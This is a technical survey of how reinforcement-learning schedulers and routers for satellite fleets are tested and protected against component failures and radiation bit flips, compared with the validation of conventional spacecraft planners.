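# Assurance of reinforcement-learning schedulers and routers for satellite fleets when components fail

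## Satellite fleets, learned controllers and the meaning of assurance

A satellite fleet, or constellation, is a group of satellites that one operator runs as a single system. Some fleets photograph the Earth, and others carry internet traffic and telephone calls. The larger fleets have too many satellites for people in a control room to watch each one in turn. In June 2022, the imaging company Planet had about 200 small Dove satellites and 21 higher-resolution SkySats. *How to Effectively Operate 100's of Satellites* (McGill, 2022) describes Planet's routine operations as fully automated, including the scheduling of contacts with ground stations.

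Operators have traditionally used deterministic planners for this work, conventional programs that return the same plan for the same inputs. Reinforcement learning is another way to obtain a controller, in which a program makes decisions in a simulator, receives a numerical score for each, and adjusts its decision rule to raise the score. Nobody wrote the resulting rule line by line, and engineers must decide whether to trust it with hardware they cannot visit. That decision is hard because links drop out, memory fills and reaction wheels wear, and a rule that worked well in a simulator without such problems may work badly when they occur.

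### Scheduling and routing

A scheduler decides what each satellite does and when. *An energy-efficient learning solution for the Agile Earth Observation Satellite Scheduling Problem* (Mercado-Martínez, Soret and Jurado-Navas, 2025) describes the task for an Earth-observation satellite as choosing which targets to observe along its orbit within limits of time, energy and memory. An agile satellite can turn about any axis, so it can look ahead, behind and to the side.

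Herrmann, Stephenson and Schaub (2024), in *Single-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Scalable Earth-Observing Satellite Constellation Operations*, model the task by dividing about three orbits into 45 six-minute intervals, in each of which the satellite enters one mode. It can image one of the next few targets, which fills its memory. It can downlink, pointing its transmitter at the Earth and sending stored images whenever a ground station is in view. It can charge, with its solar panels facing the Sun and its instruments off. Or it can desaturate its reaction wheels, the flywheels that turn a satellite by speeding up and slowing down. Small outside forces build up momentum in the wheels, and the satellite fires thrusters to shed it. Because the satellite can't charge or downlink during an imaging interval, a scheduler that only selects imaging will eventually drain the battery, fill the storage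 or leave the wheels at their maximum speed.

Operators usually make such plans on the ground. In 2016 Augenstein, Estanislao and colleagues at Google presented a planner that assigned images, downlinks and "health & safety" contacts to every satellite and ground station in a network, fast enough for human operators to step in and reschedule. The satellite then carries out the uplinked commands in open loop, meaning that even if the battery is lower than the planner assumed, the plan doesn't change until someone replans. A learned policy on board can work in closed loop, because it reads the actual battery charge before each decision.

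Whether a controller is learned is separate from whether it runs on board. The Earth Observing One mission repaired its own plans in orbit with conventional software. By contrast, in *On the Role of AI in Managing Satellite Constellations*, Stock, Fraire and colleagues (2025) developed a learned scheduler and a learned router for the European Space Agency, but running or training them on the satellites was outside the project's scope.

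A router picks the next satellite or ground station for a data packet. *Time-Variant Routing (TVR) Use Cases* (Birrane, Kuhn and colleagues, 2024), a document from the body that develops internet protocols, describes three satellites that follow one another along the same orbit, each linked to its neighbour. The leading satellite holds a message, which it can send straight down while it is over the ground station. Later, when the middle satellite is overhead, the message needs two hops, and when only the last satellite has contact, it needs three. The network changes shape because the satellites move, not because anything has failed, and planners can compute such changes in advance.

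According to *A Routing Architecture for Satellite Networks* (Li, 2025), a link will break when orbital motion is predicted to break it, but a predicted new link may not form, and any link can fail without warning. Li's design therefore divides routing between the ground and the satellites. Gateways, the large ground stations that connect the fleet to the internet, compute a path and attach a list of waypoints to each packet. The satellites forward the packet from waypoint to waypoint, and if a link fails, they compute a new path to the next waypoint.

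This is one engineer's proposal, and Li remarks that existing satellite networks are proprietary, with little public information about them. From measurements at four user terminals, *Making Sense of Constellations* (2023) infers that Starlink, SpaceX's internet fleet, also splits the decision between a central controller and the spacecraft. In its account, a global controller assigns a satellite to each terminal every 15 seconds, and a controller on the satellite schedules the traffic of the terminals assigned to it.

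### How a controller learns

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process. At each step the system is in some state s, and the controller takes an action a. A transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state s′, and a reward R gives the score for the step. A discount γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The controller should maximise the expected value of

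r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. The policy is the rule that maps states to actions. The "Markov" assumption is that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to contain everything relevant to what happens next.

The router that Stock and colleagues developed is about as small as such a process gets. The state is the satellite that holds the packet, and the action is the neighbour that receives it next. The reward is minus the delay of the hop, and their formula adds 100 when the packet reaches its destination. The policy takes the form of a Q-table, with an entry Q(s, a) for sending a packet from satellite s to satellite a. All entries start at zero. After each simulated hop, Q-learning updates one of them:

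Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[R(s, a) + γ·max Q(s′, a′)]

The learning rate α, for instance 0.05, sets how much each experience changes the entry, and the maximum is taken over the neighbours of the satellite that now has the packet. Suppose the last hop to the destination takes 20 milliseconds, so its reward is 80. The first visit raises the entry from 0 to 4, the second raises it to 7.8, and after many visits it settles near 80. One hop further back, over another link of 20 milliseconds, the entry settles near −20 + 0.9 × 80 = 52. Good values spread backwards from the destination, so any satellite in the network can route a packet by sending it to the neighbour with the largest entry. The program also makes some moves at random during training, 30 per cent at first and fewer later, because otherwise it would never try routes that look poor early on.

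A table works when there are few states. A scheduler's state includes battery charge and memory use, which vary continuously, so no table can list every combination. A neural network replaces the table, taking the state as numbers and returning a probability for each action. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a common way to train it.

The program first runs the current network in the simulator and records the results. For each action, it estimates an advantage, which is how much better the outcome was than the average expected from that state. It then adjusts the network to make actions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. A large adjustment based on one batch of experience can ruin a working policy, so PPO clips the change. Once an action's probability has moved by a set proportion, often 20 per cent, moving it further in the same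 direction brings no further gain in the training objective. The program collects fresh experience with the new network and repeats the process.

Both methods depend on a state that contains everything relevant to the decision, and in practice it rarely does. The router's state records where the packet is but not whether the neighbouring satellites work. The scheduler of Herrmann and colleagues receives eleven kinds of information, including wheel speeds, battery charge, stored data and whether the satellite is in the Earth's shadow, but none of them reports the health of a component. This situation is called a partially observed Markov decision process. The controller receives only an observation that depends on the true state, and must act on that observation or on a memory of earlier ones. Component failures make a task more like this because a fault can change how a satellite responds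 to a command before it changes any number that the controller reads.

A fleet also becomes harder to control as it grows. If ten satellites each have four possible actions, a controller for the whole fleet must choose among more than a million combinations at every step. Herrmann and colleagues avoid this by training a policy on one simulated satellite and copying it to each satellite in the fleet.

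Training a single satellite's policy takes hours to days, during which the simulated satellite runs out of battery many times. Engineers can then freeze the policy, which means that its table or network no longer changes. A frozen network returns its answer in milliseconds on a modern computer. A frozen policy still reacts, since a lower battery reading may lead to a different action, but it no longer learns. If a satellite failed yesterday, the entry in a frozen Q-table that points to it keeps its old value. The word "adaptive" in this literature can mean either reacting or learning, and the difference matters for testing. Engineers can examine a frozen policy before launch, but if a policy keeps learning in orbit, every update produces a controller that nobody has tested.

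### What a bad decision can cost

In the training set-up of Herrmann and colleagues, a "failure" receives the worst possible score, −1. A failure occurs when the battery reaches zero, a reaction wheel exceeds its maximum speed, or the data buffer overflows. The training algorithm treats these events alike, although an operator would not.

An empty battery threatens the spacecraft because the computer, radio and heaters all run on it and may not restart. A reaction wheel at its limit cannot absorb more momentum, so the satellite may lose the ability to hold its orientation. Its solar panels could then turn away from the Sun, and the battery would drain.

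An overfull buffer, on the other hand, loses data. This leaves a gap in the operator's archive, but the satellite will often pass over the same target again. Lost packets are usually just as minor. Li considers dropping them acceptable when no path to the destination exists, and ordinary internet software resends missing data.

Losing a service that other people depend on is less serious than losing a spacecraft but more serious than losing some data. Stock and colleagues mention satellites that detect floods and wildfires, and satellite telephony for emergencies in places without a terrestrial network. A router that sends one packet on a detour delays an emergency call by a fraction of a second, but one that keeps sending a whole region's traffic towards a dead satellite cuts the caller off. The overfull buffer also becomes more serious if the missing picture showed the edge of a fire. The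 seriousness of a decision therefore depends on who uses the output and how long the error lasts, and it cannot be judged from the controller's design alone.

Engineers normally reserve "safety-critical" for systems whose failure can kill or injure people. Most schedulers and routers for uncrewed fleets do not meet that definition. A scheduler that can drain a battery is mission-critical, because the owner may lose a satellite if the scheduler fails. Such a failure endangers people only indirectly, for example if the dead satellite can no longer avoid a collision. The term "safety-critical" fits much better for routing emergency calls or scheduling images that rescue teams are waiting for.

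### Verification, validation and assurance

Verification checks that a system meets its written requirements. A requirement might be that the battery never falls below 20 per cent in any of a thousand simulated days, some with a weakened solar panel. Validation checks that both the system and its requirements suit the job the system will do.

A controller can meet its requirements in simulation and still fail in orbit. In the scheduling simulator of Stock and colleagues, taking an image uses no battery power. They justify this as a simplification for instruments that need little power. That is reasonable for many cameras, but the instruments they have in mind include radar, which sends out its own pulses and can need a lot of power. A scheduler could therefore meet every battery requirement in the simulator and still drain a radar satellite's battery. Routers are also hard to simulate realistically.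 Li points out that a meaningful simulation depends on the exact statistics of how inter-satellite links behave, and that these are not public.

Assurance is the wider task of giving the people who must approve a system good grounds for confidence in it. The evidence includes verification and validation results, analyses, and records of details such as which version of the policy the engineers tested and which failures their simulator could not represent. Higher stakes require more evidence. An operator who risks losing an afternoon's pictures can reasonably accept less than one who risks losing the satellite.

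### Fault detection and safe mode

Spacecraft also have fault detection, isolation and recovery (FDIR), which does not rely on the scheduler being right. A fault is a defect in a component, and a failure is the loss of function that may follow. FDIR is meant to prevent faults from leading to failures. Detection means recognizing that something is wrong, usually because a measurement has left its permitted range. Isolation means finding the component responsible. Recovery means restoring the function, perhaps by restarting the component or switching to a spare.

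Planet automated part of this work from the ground, and McGill shows the logic. During a contact, scripts compare the satellite's telemetry with set limits and check its event records. If they find one known anomaly and more than two minutes of the contact remain, they select a stored response, such as switching a unit off and on, and check whether it worked. If repeated attempts fail, they command safe mode, in which the satellite stops its mission work and protects its power and communications. If they find more than one anomaly, they command safe mode directly. An engineer can read this logic quickly and test every branch, which is impossible with a neural network.

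Safe mode limits the damage from a bad schedule. If it starts while the battery still holds some charge, the operator loses days of observation but keeps the satellite. Designers may also place limits around the policy, such as action masks and shields, but fault detection, isolation and recovery (FDIR) has to work even when those limits have failed and a component is broken as well. Protecting one satellite also affects the rest of the fleet. Birrane and colleagues note that a node short of power or close to a thermal limit may switch off its radios, which changes the paths available to other nodes. The router then has to find a way around that satellite, just as it would if the satellite had broken.

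## What fails in a satellite fleet and how tests reproduce it

Engineers can rarely break a working satellite to see how its controller responds, so they break simulated ones, a practice called failure injection. They delete a satellite from the simulation, block a link or reduce a satellite's memory, and record what the scheduler or router does. Two tests in which ten satellites fail can differ greatly in difficulty, depending on what else the simulator does at that moment.

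### Satellites, links and ground stations

A routing simulator usually stores the fleet as a graph, with a node for each satellite or ground station and an edge for each usable link. To fail a satellite, the engineer deletes its node and every edge that touches it. The simulator also needs a rule for packets the router might send to the missing satellite. It can discard them, return them to the sender after a delay, or prevent the router from choosing that satellite. The last option makes the test easiest because the router cannot make the mistake. In a scheduling simulator, the lost satellite stops taking pictures, and the engineer measures how many of its targets the other satellites photograph instead.

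A deleted node represents a satellite that has failed completely. Real satellites often lose one function and keep the rest. One with a broken camera can still pass on packets, and one with a faulty reaction wheel may still take pictures. *Fault Resilience of Reinforcement-Based Satellite Autonomous Task Scheduling*, by Nagano and Schaub, investigates reaction wheel faults. To simulate a partial failure, the engineer keeps the node and changes what the satellite can do.

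A test can represent a failed link by deleting an edge from the network graph. For laser links, how long the edge stays deleted matters, because the two terminals have to find each other again before data can flow. Advanced Television's *SpaceX reveals Starlink laser capacity* reports that the fastest such acquisition on Starlink took 12 seconds, whereas TechSpot reports that SpaceX can change its laser routes within milliseconds. Traffic therefore has to take another route for at least several seconds, and a test that restores the edge immediately omits this period. A good simulator also sometimes prevents a link from forming, since Li warns that a predicted link may not appear. Simulators that compute links from orbital positions alone don't reproduce this failure.

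An engineer simulates a failed ground contact by cancelling an access window, a period when the satellite is in view of the station. In the scheduling model of Herrmann and colleagues, a satellite that chooses to downlink during a cancelled window would spend six minutes pointing at the Earth and send nothing. The damage appears later, when the unsent images leave no room for new ones. Closing a station that provides a tenth of all windows is a harsher test than cancelling a tenth at random, because some satellites will lose several contacts in a row. With random cancellations, the next window will probably work.

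### What makes a test hard

A permanent failure lasts until the end of the simulated run, while a transient one ends sooner. Transient failures can be harder to handle, because a router needs to find a way around a dead satellite only once but must make a new decision each time a link drops and returns, which may be every few minutes.

Whether the failure is detected usually matters more. Suppose a satellite's frozen Q-table has an entry of 80 for one neighbour and 52 for another, and the better neighbour fails. If the simulator detects the failure and removes that neighbour from the choices, the satellite sends packets through the other one, and they arrive a little later. If the failure goes undetected, the satellite sends every packet to the dead neighbour until someone intervenes. The router would look robust in the first test and useless in the second solely because of the detector,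 which is not part of the learned policy and may not exist yet.

Real detectors are slow and incomplete. *Failure prognostics on large constellations with selected use of AI* (Brighenti, 2024) describes a reaction wheel in orbit with hidden degradation. Software from Brighenti's company, SATE, flagged it almost two days before the satellite entered safe mode. In a simulated test of the same software, 82.1 per cent of its correct alerts were for problems that standard fault detection missed. These are a vendor's figures for its own product, but a test that assumes instant detection leaves out this kind of delay. ESA's *AI-based on-board reconfigurable FDIR and lifetime prediction for constellations*, which describes a project with SATE, adds that engineers may not be able to test or simulate every operating context before launch.

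Test results also depend on when the part fails. If it is broken from the start of a run, the satellite may have a full battery, an empty memory and plenty of time for the scheduler to adjust. If it breaks midway, the satellite may already be low on charge with its memory nearly full. Some researchers also retrain the policy after the failure, which shows how well the training procedure adapts but not what the policy already in orbit would have done in the meantime.

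Simulators often draw failures independently, as if each satellite rolled its own die. A router that uses h satellites, each out of service with probability p, then has a working route with probability

(1 − p)^h

With p = 1 per cent, a fixed route of ten satellites works 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4 per cent, of the time. With p = 5 per cent, this falls to about 60 per cent. The router needs a different route the rest of the time. Detours help a great deal if satellites fail independently. With p = 1 per cent, three ten-satellite routes with no satellite in common are all broken only about 0.09 per cent of the time.

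Now suppose that a common cause disables the whole fleet 1 per cent of the time and that nothing else ever fails. Each satellite is out of service as often as before. A single route now works 99 per cent of the time, more often than when satellites fail independently. But all three routes fail together 1 per cent of the time, about eleven times as often as before, and no router can find a way around that. Random deletions therefore overstate the performance of a router whose strength is finding detours.

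A solar storm is one such common cause, since it raises drag and radiation for many satellites at once. A bad software update is another. The cause can also lie outside the fleet. In its half-yearly report to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, SpaceX (2026) lists three occasions on which a satellite could not make a collision-avoidance manoeuvre because Space-Track.org, a website that distributes collision warnings, was temporarily down. Satellites built alike can also share a defect. In 2024, SpaceX found a common issue in a small group of its first-version satellites, according to Engadget's *Don't lose sleep over reports of 260 Starlink satellites deorbiting*. Similarly, if a fleet copies one learned policy to every satellite, they all share any defect in that policy.

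### How often satellites and laser links fail

SpaceX's report also has data for estimating how often satellites are lost. It lists "disposal failures", which for the newer generation means satellites that lost the ability to manoeuvre effectively after leaving their initial orbit. There were four, one in March 2026 and three in June. The report doesn't state the size of the fleet, but it can be estimated from the manoeuvre counts. The older satellites made 65,137 manoeuvres in half a year, at an average of about 36 per satellite per year, so there were about 3,600 of them. The same arithmetic gives about 6,200 newer ones. The total of about 9,800 is reasonably close to the figure of over 10,200 satellites in orbit in the FCC's *Erratum* (2026).

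Four failures among 9,800 satellites in the seven months from December to June come to about 0.07 per cent per satellite per year. At that rate, a fleet of 500 would expect

500 × 0.0007 = 0.35

losses a year, or one about every three years. Four events are a thin basis for a rate. A 95 per cent confidence interval, which assumes independent failures, runs from about 0.1 to 0.9 losses a year. Independence is doubtful here as well. Three of the four failures fell within twelve days, and for all four SpaceX suspects the hardware and says that it has removed "sensitive components" from future designs.

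According to the same document, SpaceX began deorbiting 415 satellites in the six months to the end of May, a rate of about 8.5 per cent a year, or 42 satellites a year in a fleet of 500. Most of these satellites had not failed in the ordinary sense. SpaceX says it retires satellites based on long-term reliability forecasts and may deorbit a considerable number that would never have failed. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX vaporizes 260 Starlink satellites in six months using Earth's atmosphere* gives a different figure because it counts satellites that burned up in the period, many of which had begun their descent earlier.

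An operator knows in advance when a retired satellite will leave the network. Based on these figures, a realistic test for a Starlink-like fleet would include many announced removals and very few sudden losses. It would also need failures that neither figure covers, such as a satellite that can still steer but has lost its radio or a laser. SpaceX does not report those failures, and it complains that few other operators have to publish comparable data. An operator with older satellites, or only a few, has little reason to assume that the 0.07 per cent figure applies to its own fleet.

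Published figures for laser links give uptimes rather than failure rates. The SpaceX conference abstract *Achieving ⪆99% link uptime* (2024) describes a network of over 5,000 laser terminals with link uptime above 99 per cent. A link that is down 1 per cent of the time loses 14.4 minutes a day on average. It could have 72 interruptions of 12 seconds each day, or work all year except for a single outage of about three and a half days. A router could wait out the short interruptions, but it would have to replace the link during the long outage. Advanced Television reports 266,141 laser acquisitions a day, which suggests that the network constantly makes and breaks links, although TechSpot reports that some last for weeks. An engineer who gives every simulated link a 1 per cent chance of being down matches the average downtime but must still guess how long each outage lasts.

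### Lost storage and a corrupted policy

A satellite stores both its images and its policy in memory. Losing part of the image storage leaves less room for images but doesn't change the policy, whereas radiation that corrupts the policy may make the satellite use its storage badly even when all of it still works.

A simulator can represent lost storage by lowering the memory's capacity. Suppose a memory that held 100 images can now hold only 60, and 55 are already stored. If the scheduler's reading is based on the new capacity, it shows the memory as 92 per cent full, and the scheduler will probably choose to downlink. If the test hides the fault by basing the reading on the original capacity, it shows 55 per cent. The scheduler then keeps taking images, and the sixth new one overflows the memory. A storage fault can also destroy images already taken. The engineer then has to decide whether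 to report the loss to the scheduler, which will otherwise treat those targets as finished.

A policy usually becomes corrupted through a single-event upset, in which a charged particle passes through a memory chip and leaves enough charge to flip a stored bit. A particle that hits several neighbouring cells causes a multi-bit upset. Engineers call these faults transient because they do not damage the chip, but the wrong value stays in memory until something rewrites it, so the policy can stay corrupted for months.

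*Glass Box at Orbit* (2026), a preprint about small satellites, gives a rate of about 10⁻⁵ upsets per bit per day for one type of memory at an altitude of 550 kilometres. A Q-table for one destination in a fleet of 500, with four neighbours per satellite and 32 bits per entry, occupies 64,000 bits. At that rate it would have an upset about every day and a half, and a neural network with 10,000 weights would have about three a day. Rates differ for other chips and orbits, so these figures show only that upsets are worth testing for. Memory in the commercial hardware that small satellites use typically has no error correction, according to *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (Ma and Bloom, 2026).

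What one flip does depends on which bit it hits. A standard 32-bit number consists of a sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits, and its value is

± 1.fraction × 2^(exponent − 127)

The number 0.5 is 1.0 × 2⁻¹, so its exponent field contains 126, which is 01111110 in binary. Flipping the top bit gives 11111110, or 254. The value becomes 2^(254 − 127) = 2¹²⁷, which is about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Most other flips do far less:

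| Bit flipped in 0.5 | New value |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.0 |
| Top fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | about 0.50000006 |

In a neural network, a weight of 10³⁸ outweighs everything else the affected neuron receives, at every decision. Damage to a Q-table is more local. In the routing example, the top exponent bit of the entry 52 is 1, so flipping it changes the entry to almost zero, and the router stops using a good neighbour. Flipping the next exponent bit changes the entry to about 10²¹, and the satellite then sends every packet to that neighbour, even if that neighbour has failed.

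Many on-board networks store their weights as 8-bit integers to save memory and power. These integers have no exponent, so a bit flip can't move a weight outside a fixed range. Ma and Bloom note that this removes most of the catastrophic cases, but that each remaining bit matters more.

### Bit-flip experiments on learned policies

The experiment closest in form to a routing table comes from robot navigation. In *Analyzing and Improving Fault Tolerance of Learning-Based Navigation Systems*, Wan, Anwar and colleagues (2021) trained policies to cross a grid to a goal without entering a trap. The policies were either Q-tables or neural networks, and all used 8-bit numbers. The researchers flipped random bits at various rates, or held bits permanently at 0 or 1, and repeated each case 1,000 times, enough to estimate the success rate to within about one percentage point.

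Bit flips that stayed in memory did far more harm than those that affected a single decision, which made almost no difference because the policy could correct a wrong step with the next one. Bits held at 1 during training were especially damaging for the neural networks. Training failed noticeably with 0.2 per cent of the bits held at 1, whereas holding up to 0.7 per cent at 0 had a negligible effect. The weights contained about seven times as many 0 bits as 1 bits, so holding a bit at 1 was more likely to change its value, and the change tended to produce a large weight.

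Table-based and neural-network policies could both recover from bit flips if training continued, although the tables needed about twice as many practice runs. A frozen policy in orbit can't recover this way, so a person or another system has to restore it. Wan and colleagues also injected faults into a simulated drone that steered by camera. Flips in the stored weights did more harm than flips in the intermediate results, and the last layer, which chooses the action, was the most vulnerable.

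A follow-up experiment, *FRL-FI* (Wan, Anwar and colleagues, 2022), is closer to a fleet. Twelve simulated agents learned in different mazes and sent their policies to a central server, which averaged them and sent the result back. Faults in the server did more harm than faults in one agent, because averaging diluted an individual agent's error, while the server's errors reached every agent. Similarly, an error in the ground computer that holds the master copy of a fleet's policy would reach every satellite if it occurred before upload. Unlike the agents, satellites with frozen policies do not average them, so a bit flip on board one satellite is not diluted but also does not spread to the others.

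Both studies flipped bits in software, whereas *Neutrons Sensitivity of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies on EdgeAI Accelerators* (Bodmann, Saveriano and colleagues, 2024) put a real chip in a neutron beam. For about 62 hours, the chip, Google's Coral Edge TPU, ran learned policies that controlled four simulated walking or hopping bodies. The beam delivered about 3.5 million neutrons per square centimetre every second, whereas about 13 naturally reach each square centimetre of ground every hour. The researchers compared the chip's outputs with correct ones and counted silent errors, in which the chip returned a wrong answer without warning, separately from crashes.

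Scaled to natural conditions on the ground, the worst policy's error rate was 176 per billion hours, including 114 silent errors. Bodmann and colleagues compare this with a limit of 10 for safety-critical devices such as those in self-driving cars. For 500 chips running all year, that is about 0.8 errors a year. The rate does not apply in orbit, where a satellite meets far more radiation, much of it protons and heavier ions. The consequences of the errors are more informative than the rate. In the vast majority of cases a fault made the simulated body fail, and in others the run finished with the wrong speed, position or reward.

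This seems to contradict the finding that single wrong decisions hardly matter. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. A hopping robot that places its foot badly once may fall, while an agent in a maze can step back. The chip also kept the policy's weights in its own memory, so a corrupted weight could affect many steps. A scheduler that chooses a mode every six minutes is usually more like the agent in the maze, since it can usually take a missed picture later. When the battery is nearly empty, it is more like the robot, because it may not recover from one wrong choice.

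None of these policies scheduled satellites or routed packets, and none ran on space hardware. Researchers have tested bit flips in neural networks meant for other jobs on satellites. *Machine Learning in Space* (2024) reports 19,800 single flips in three networks that analyse satellite images. Most had a negligible effect, though one flipped exponent bit can turn a weight of 12.38 into about 53 billion. *Fault injection analysis of Real NVP normalising flow model* (2025) describes similar injections into a network that detects satellite faults. *A Case for Application-Aware Space Radiation Tolerance in Orbital Computing* (2024) reports experiments with payload hardware of the Chaohu-1 radar satellite and a radiation emulator. Its method, RedNet, protects a network according to how sensitive each layer is, and reportedly reduced the influence of radiation errors to almost zero. *Space Processor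 Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) does test learned controllers on space processors, but it measures only how quickly they run. An operator would still have to test how a learned scheduler behaves with a damaged policy.

### Protecting the stored policy

Error-correcting memory adds check bits to each stored word. A common arrangement stores 64 bits of data with eight check bits, chosen so that any single flip produces a distinctive pattern of mismatches. The memory can then locate the flipped bit and restore it. It can detect two flipped bits but can't repair them. With three or more, it may miss the error or change the wrong bit.

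Corrected words still collect new errors if nothing rewrites them, so the computer regularly reads through the memory, repairs single flips and stores the result. This is scrubbing. The aim is to reach each word before a second flip does. The network of 10,000 weights fills 5,000 words of 72 bits, including check bits. At 10⁻⁵ upsets per bit per day, a given word receives a flip with probability 0.00072 in a day. With one scrub a day, the chance that some word collects two flips before the scrub is about

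5,000 × 0.00072² / 2 ≈ 0.0013

or once in roughly two years. Scrubbing every hour makes it once in about fifty years.

This calculation assumes that every particle flips one bit. In their simulations, Ma and Bloom let about a third of strikes hit more than one neighbouring bit, with an average of 2.65 bits per strike. If those bits belong to the same word, the code can't repair them however often the computer scrubs. Designers can reduce the problem by placing the bits of a word far apart on the chip. Ma and Bloom propose a software remedy that trains a network so that a damaged weight can be reconstructed from the remaining ones. Across six tasks, their method roughly doubled the permissible time between scrubs when the network's error was allowed to rise by 5 per cent, while standard error correction multiplied it by 1.62. The tasks involved predicting numbers, and none used reinforcement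 learning.

A checksum covers the whole policy. Engineers compute a short number from all the policy's bits before launch, and the satellite recomputes it periodically. If the two numbers differ, the satellite can reload the policy from a protected copy. With a 32-bit checksum, random corruption has about a one in four billion chance of going undetected. The method suits a frozen policy especially well because nothing should change it after launch. A policy that kept learning in orbit would need a new checksum after every update. The checksum and the spare copy also need protection because they too are stored in memory.

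Triple redundancy protects the calculation as well as the storage. Three computers each work out the action, and the satellite carries out whatever at least two of them choose. If each is wrong independently 1 per cent of the time, a wrong majority occurs at most about 0.03 per cent of the time. This takes more than three times the chip area and power, and the circuit that counts the votes can fail too. Each computer also needs its own copy of the policy because, as *Glass Box at Orbit* points out, if all three read the same damaged weights, they will produce the same wrong answer.

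Lower-overhead defences use what engineers know about the policy. Wan and colleagues recorded the range of values in each layer after training, added a 10 per cent margin and skipped any calculation that used a value outside it. Under bit flips, this doubled the success rate in the grid and improved the drone's flight by 39 per cent on their measure, while adding less than 3 per cent to the running time. Such a check easily catches a weight of 10³⁸ but will usually miss a change from 0.5 to 0.75.

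Amarnath and Chatterjee, in *A Novel Approach to Error Resilience in Online Reinforcement Learning*, derive the limits from statistics that the program collects while the policy learns. In their test on a balancing pendulum, they set a neuron's output to zero if it lay more than 31.6 standard deviations from its mean. Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that this rule zeroes at most one in a thousand correct values. They don't apply the method to the final layer, because a zero there could itself change the action. They suggest triple redundancy for that layer instead.

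Training can also prepare a network for errors. *BERRY* (2023) flipped bits while training drone policies so that they would tolerate memory errors caused by running chips at low voltage. *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training* (Vinck, Jonckers and colleagues, 2025) reports up to three times better fault tolerance from this kind of training, though outside reinforcement learning. The method needs no extra hardware, but engineers have to verify the resulting policy again.

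Each defence misses some faults, so *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) recommends combining error correction and scrubbing for memory, replication for critical calculations and plausibility checks on outputs. Watchdogs, timers that restart a computer when it stops responding, are another layer. They catch crashes, but *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) notes that they may miss a program that keeps running and gives wrong answers. For example, a corrupted scheduler may return a valid but wrong command every six minutes.

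Tests should therefore inject bit flips with the protections both on and off, and record how long a damaged policy stays in control before the damage is detected. They also need to cover failed repairs. The Aerospace Corporation's *Cause bit flip on memory via single event upsets* includes a requirement that a spacecraft detect memory errors and recover from them, or enter a known safe state, and testing the learned policy alone does not exercise either response.

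## How deterministic planners are tested and what changes when the planner is learned

Spacecraft have run conventional planners without a person approving each plan since 1999, when NASA's experimental Remote Agent software controlled the Deep Space 1 probe for about two days. The testers of Remote Agent and two later planners published what they checked and which defects they found. Much of their method relies on a complete plan and a written set of rules, and a learned controller may have neither.

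### Checking plans and the models behind them

According to *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (Smith, Feather and Muscettola, 2000), a planner can fail by returning no plan within the time limit or by returning a plan that breaks a requirement. A timer is enough to detect the first failure. To detect the second, the team wrote the requirements as logical statements, and a program checked every plan against them. A typical statement has the form "if the plan contains activity A, it also contains activity B, at the right time relative to A".

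The planner worked from a domain model, a description of what the spacecraft can do and under which constraints. The checking program also converted these constraints into logical statements so it could check whether plans satisfied the model. But a plan can satisfy a faulty model, so the team needed requirements from outside the model as well. Spacecraft engineers reviewed plain-English versions of those requirements.

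On Earth Observing One, much of the effort went into reviewing the model. Cichy, Chien and colleagues (2004), in *Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent*, describe how specialists in each part of the satellite studied the commands the software could send and listed how they could do harm. Chien (2022), in *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy*, puts the number of such hazards at over 80. The team then placed safeguards in several layers. Hyperion, one of the cameras, would overheat if left on for more than 19 minutes, so CASPER, the planner, scheduled each switch-off together with the switch-on. A second program timed the camera and turned it off if necessary, and the satellite's basic flight software would do the same if both failed.

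The team generated some of the second program's checks automatically from CASPER's model, which saves work but also copies any mistakes in the model. In a sample printed in the paper, a comment describes Hyperion's cover as open during calibration, but the code beneath it requires the cover to be closed, as does the check generated from that code. This may only be an error in the printed example. A program comparing the code with the check would find that they agree, so someone who knows the camera has to judge whether they are right.

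Cichy and colleagues also gave CASPER old observation requests and compared its commands with those the ground team had written for the same requests. If two commands came in a different order, the model might lack a constraint the ground team knew about.

A plan that passes these checks is permissible but may still be poor, so engineers can also compare it with the best possible plan, at least on small problems. If the best schedule yields 50 images and the planner's yields 47, the gap is 6 per cent. The gap may be larger with a thousand targets than with ten. Finding the best schedule is harder on large problems because the number of possibilities grows so quickly. A satellite that chooses among four modes in each of 45 intervals has 4⁴⁵, or about 10²⁷, possible schedules. Exact solvers avoid trying them all by proving that whole groups of schedules cannot beat the best one found so far,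 but the time they need can still grow very steeply with the size of the problem. Optimal routes are easier to compute, because Dijkstra's algorithm finds the shortest path exactly even in a large network, provided that the delays it receives are correct and don't change while the packet travels.

### Tests of replanning on the Mars 2020 rover

The planner on NASA's Perseverance rover, in use since October 2023, revises its schedule during the day. It takes activities in order of priority, gives each a slot that satisfies the constraints, and never moves an activity it has already placed. It plans again when the rover wakes, when a timer runs out, or when an activity fails or ends much earlier or later than expected.

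*In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) describes how testers provoked such events. In one test, activity C could start only if A had succeeded and B had finished. While the plan was running, the tester sent a command that made A fail. The planner correctly dropped C, and the activities after it still ran because their conditions allowed for C's absence. In other tests, an activity ran past its cut-off time or lacked the command file it needed.

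The campaign covered 154 requirements and found 57 anomalies. Several of the critical anomalies concerned heating. The rover must warm its motors and instruments before using them, and the time this takes depends on the outside temperature. *Trusted Autonomy on Mars* (Reich and Chien, 2025) gives a later count of 182 test cases and 59 problem reports, plus six anomalies that appeared only in flight.

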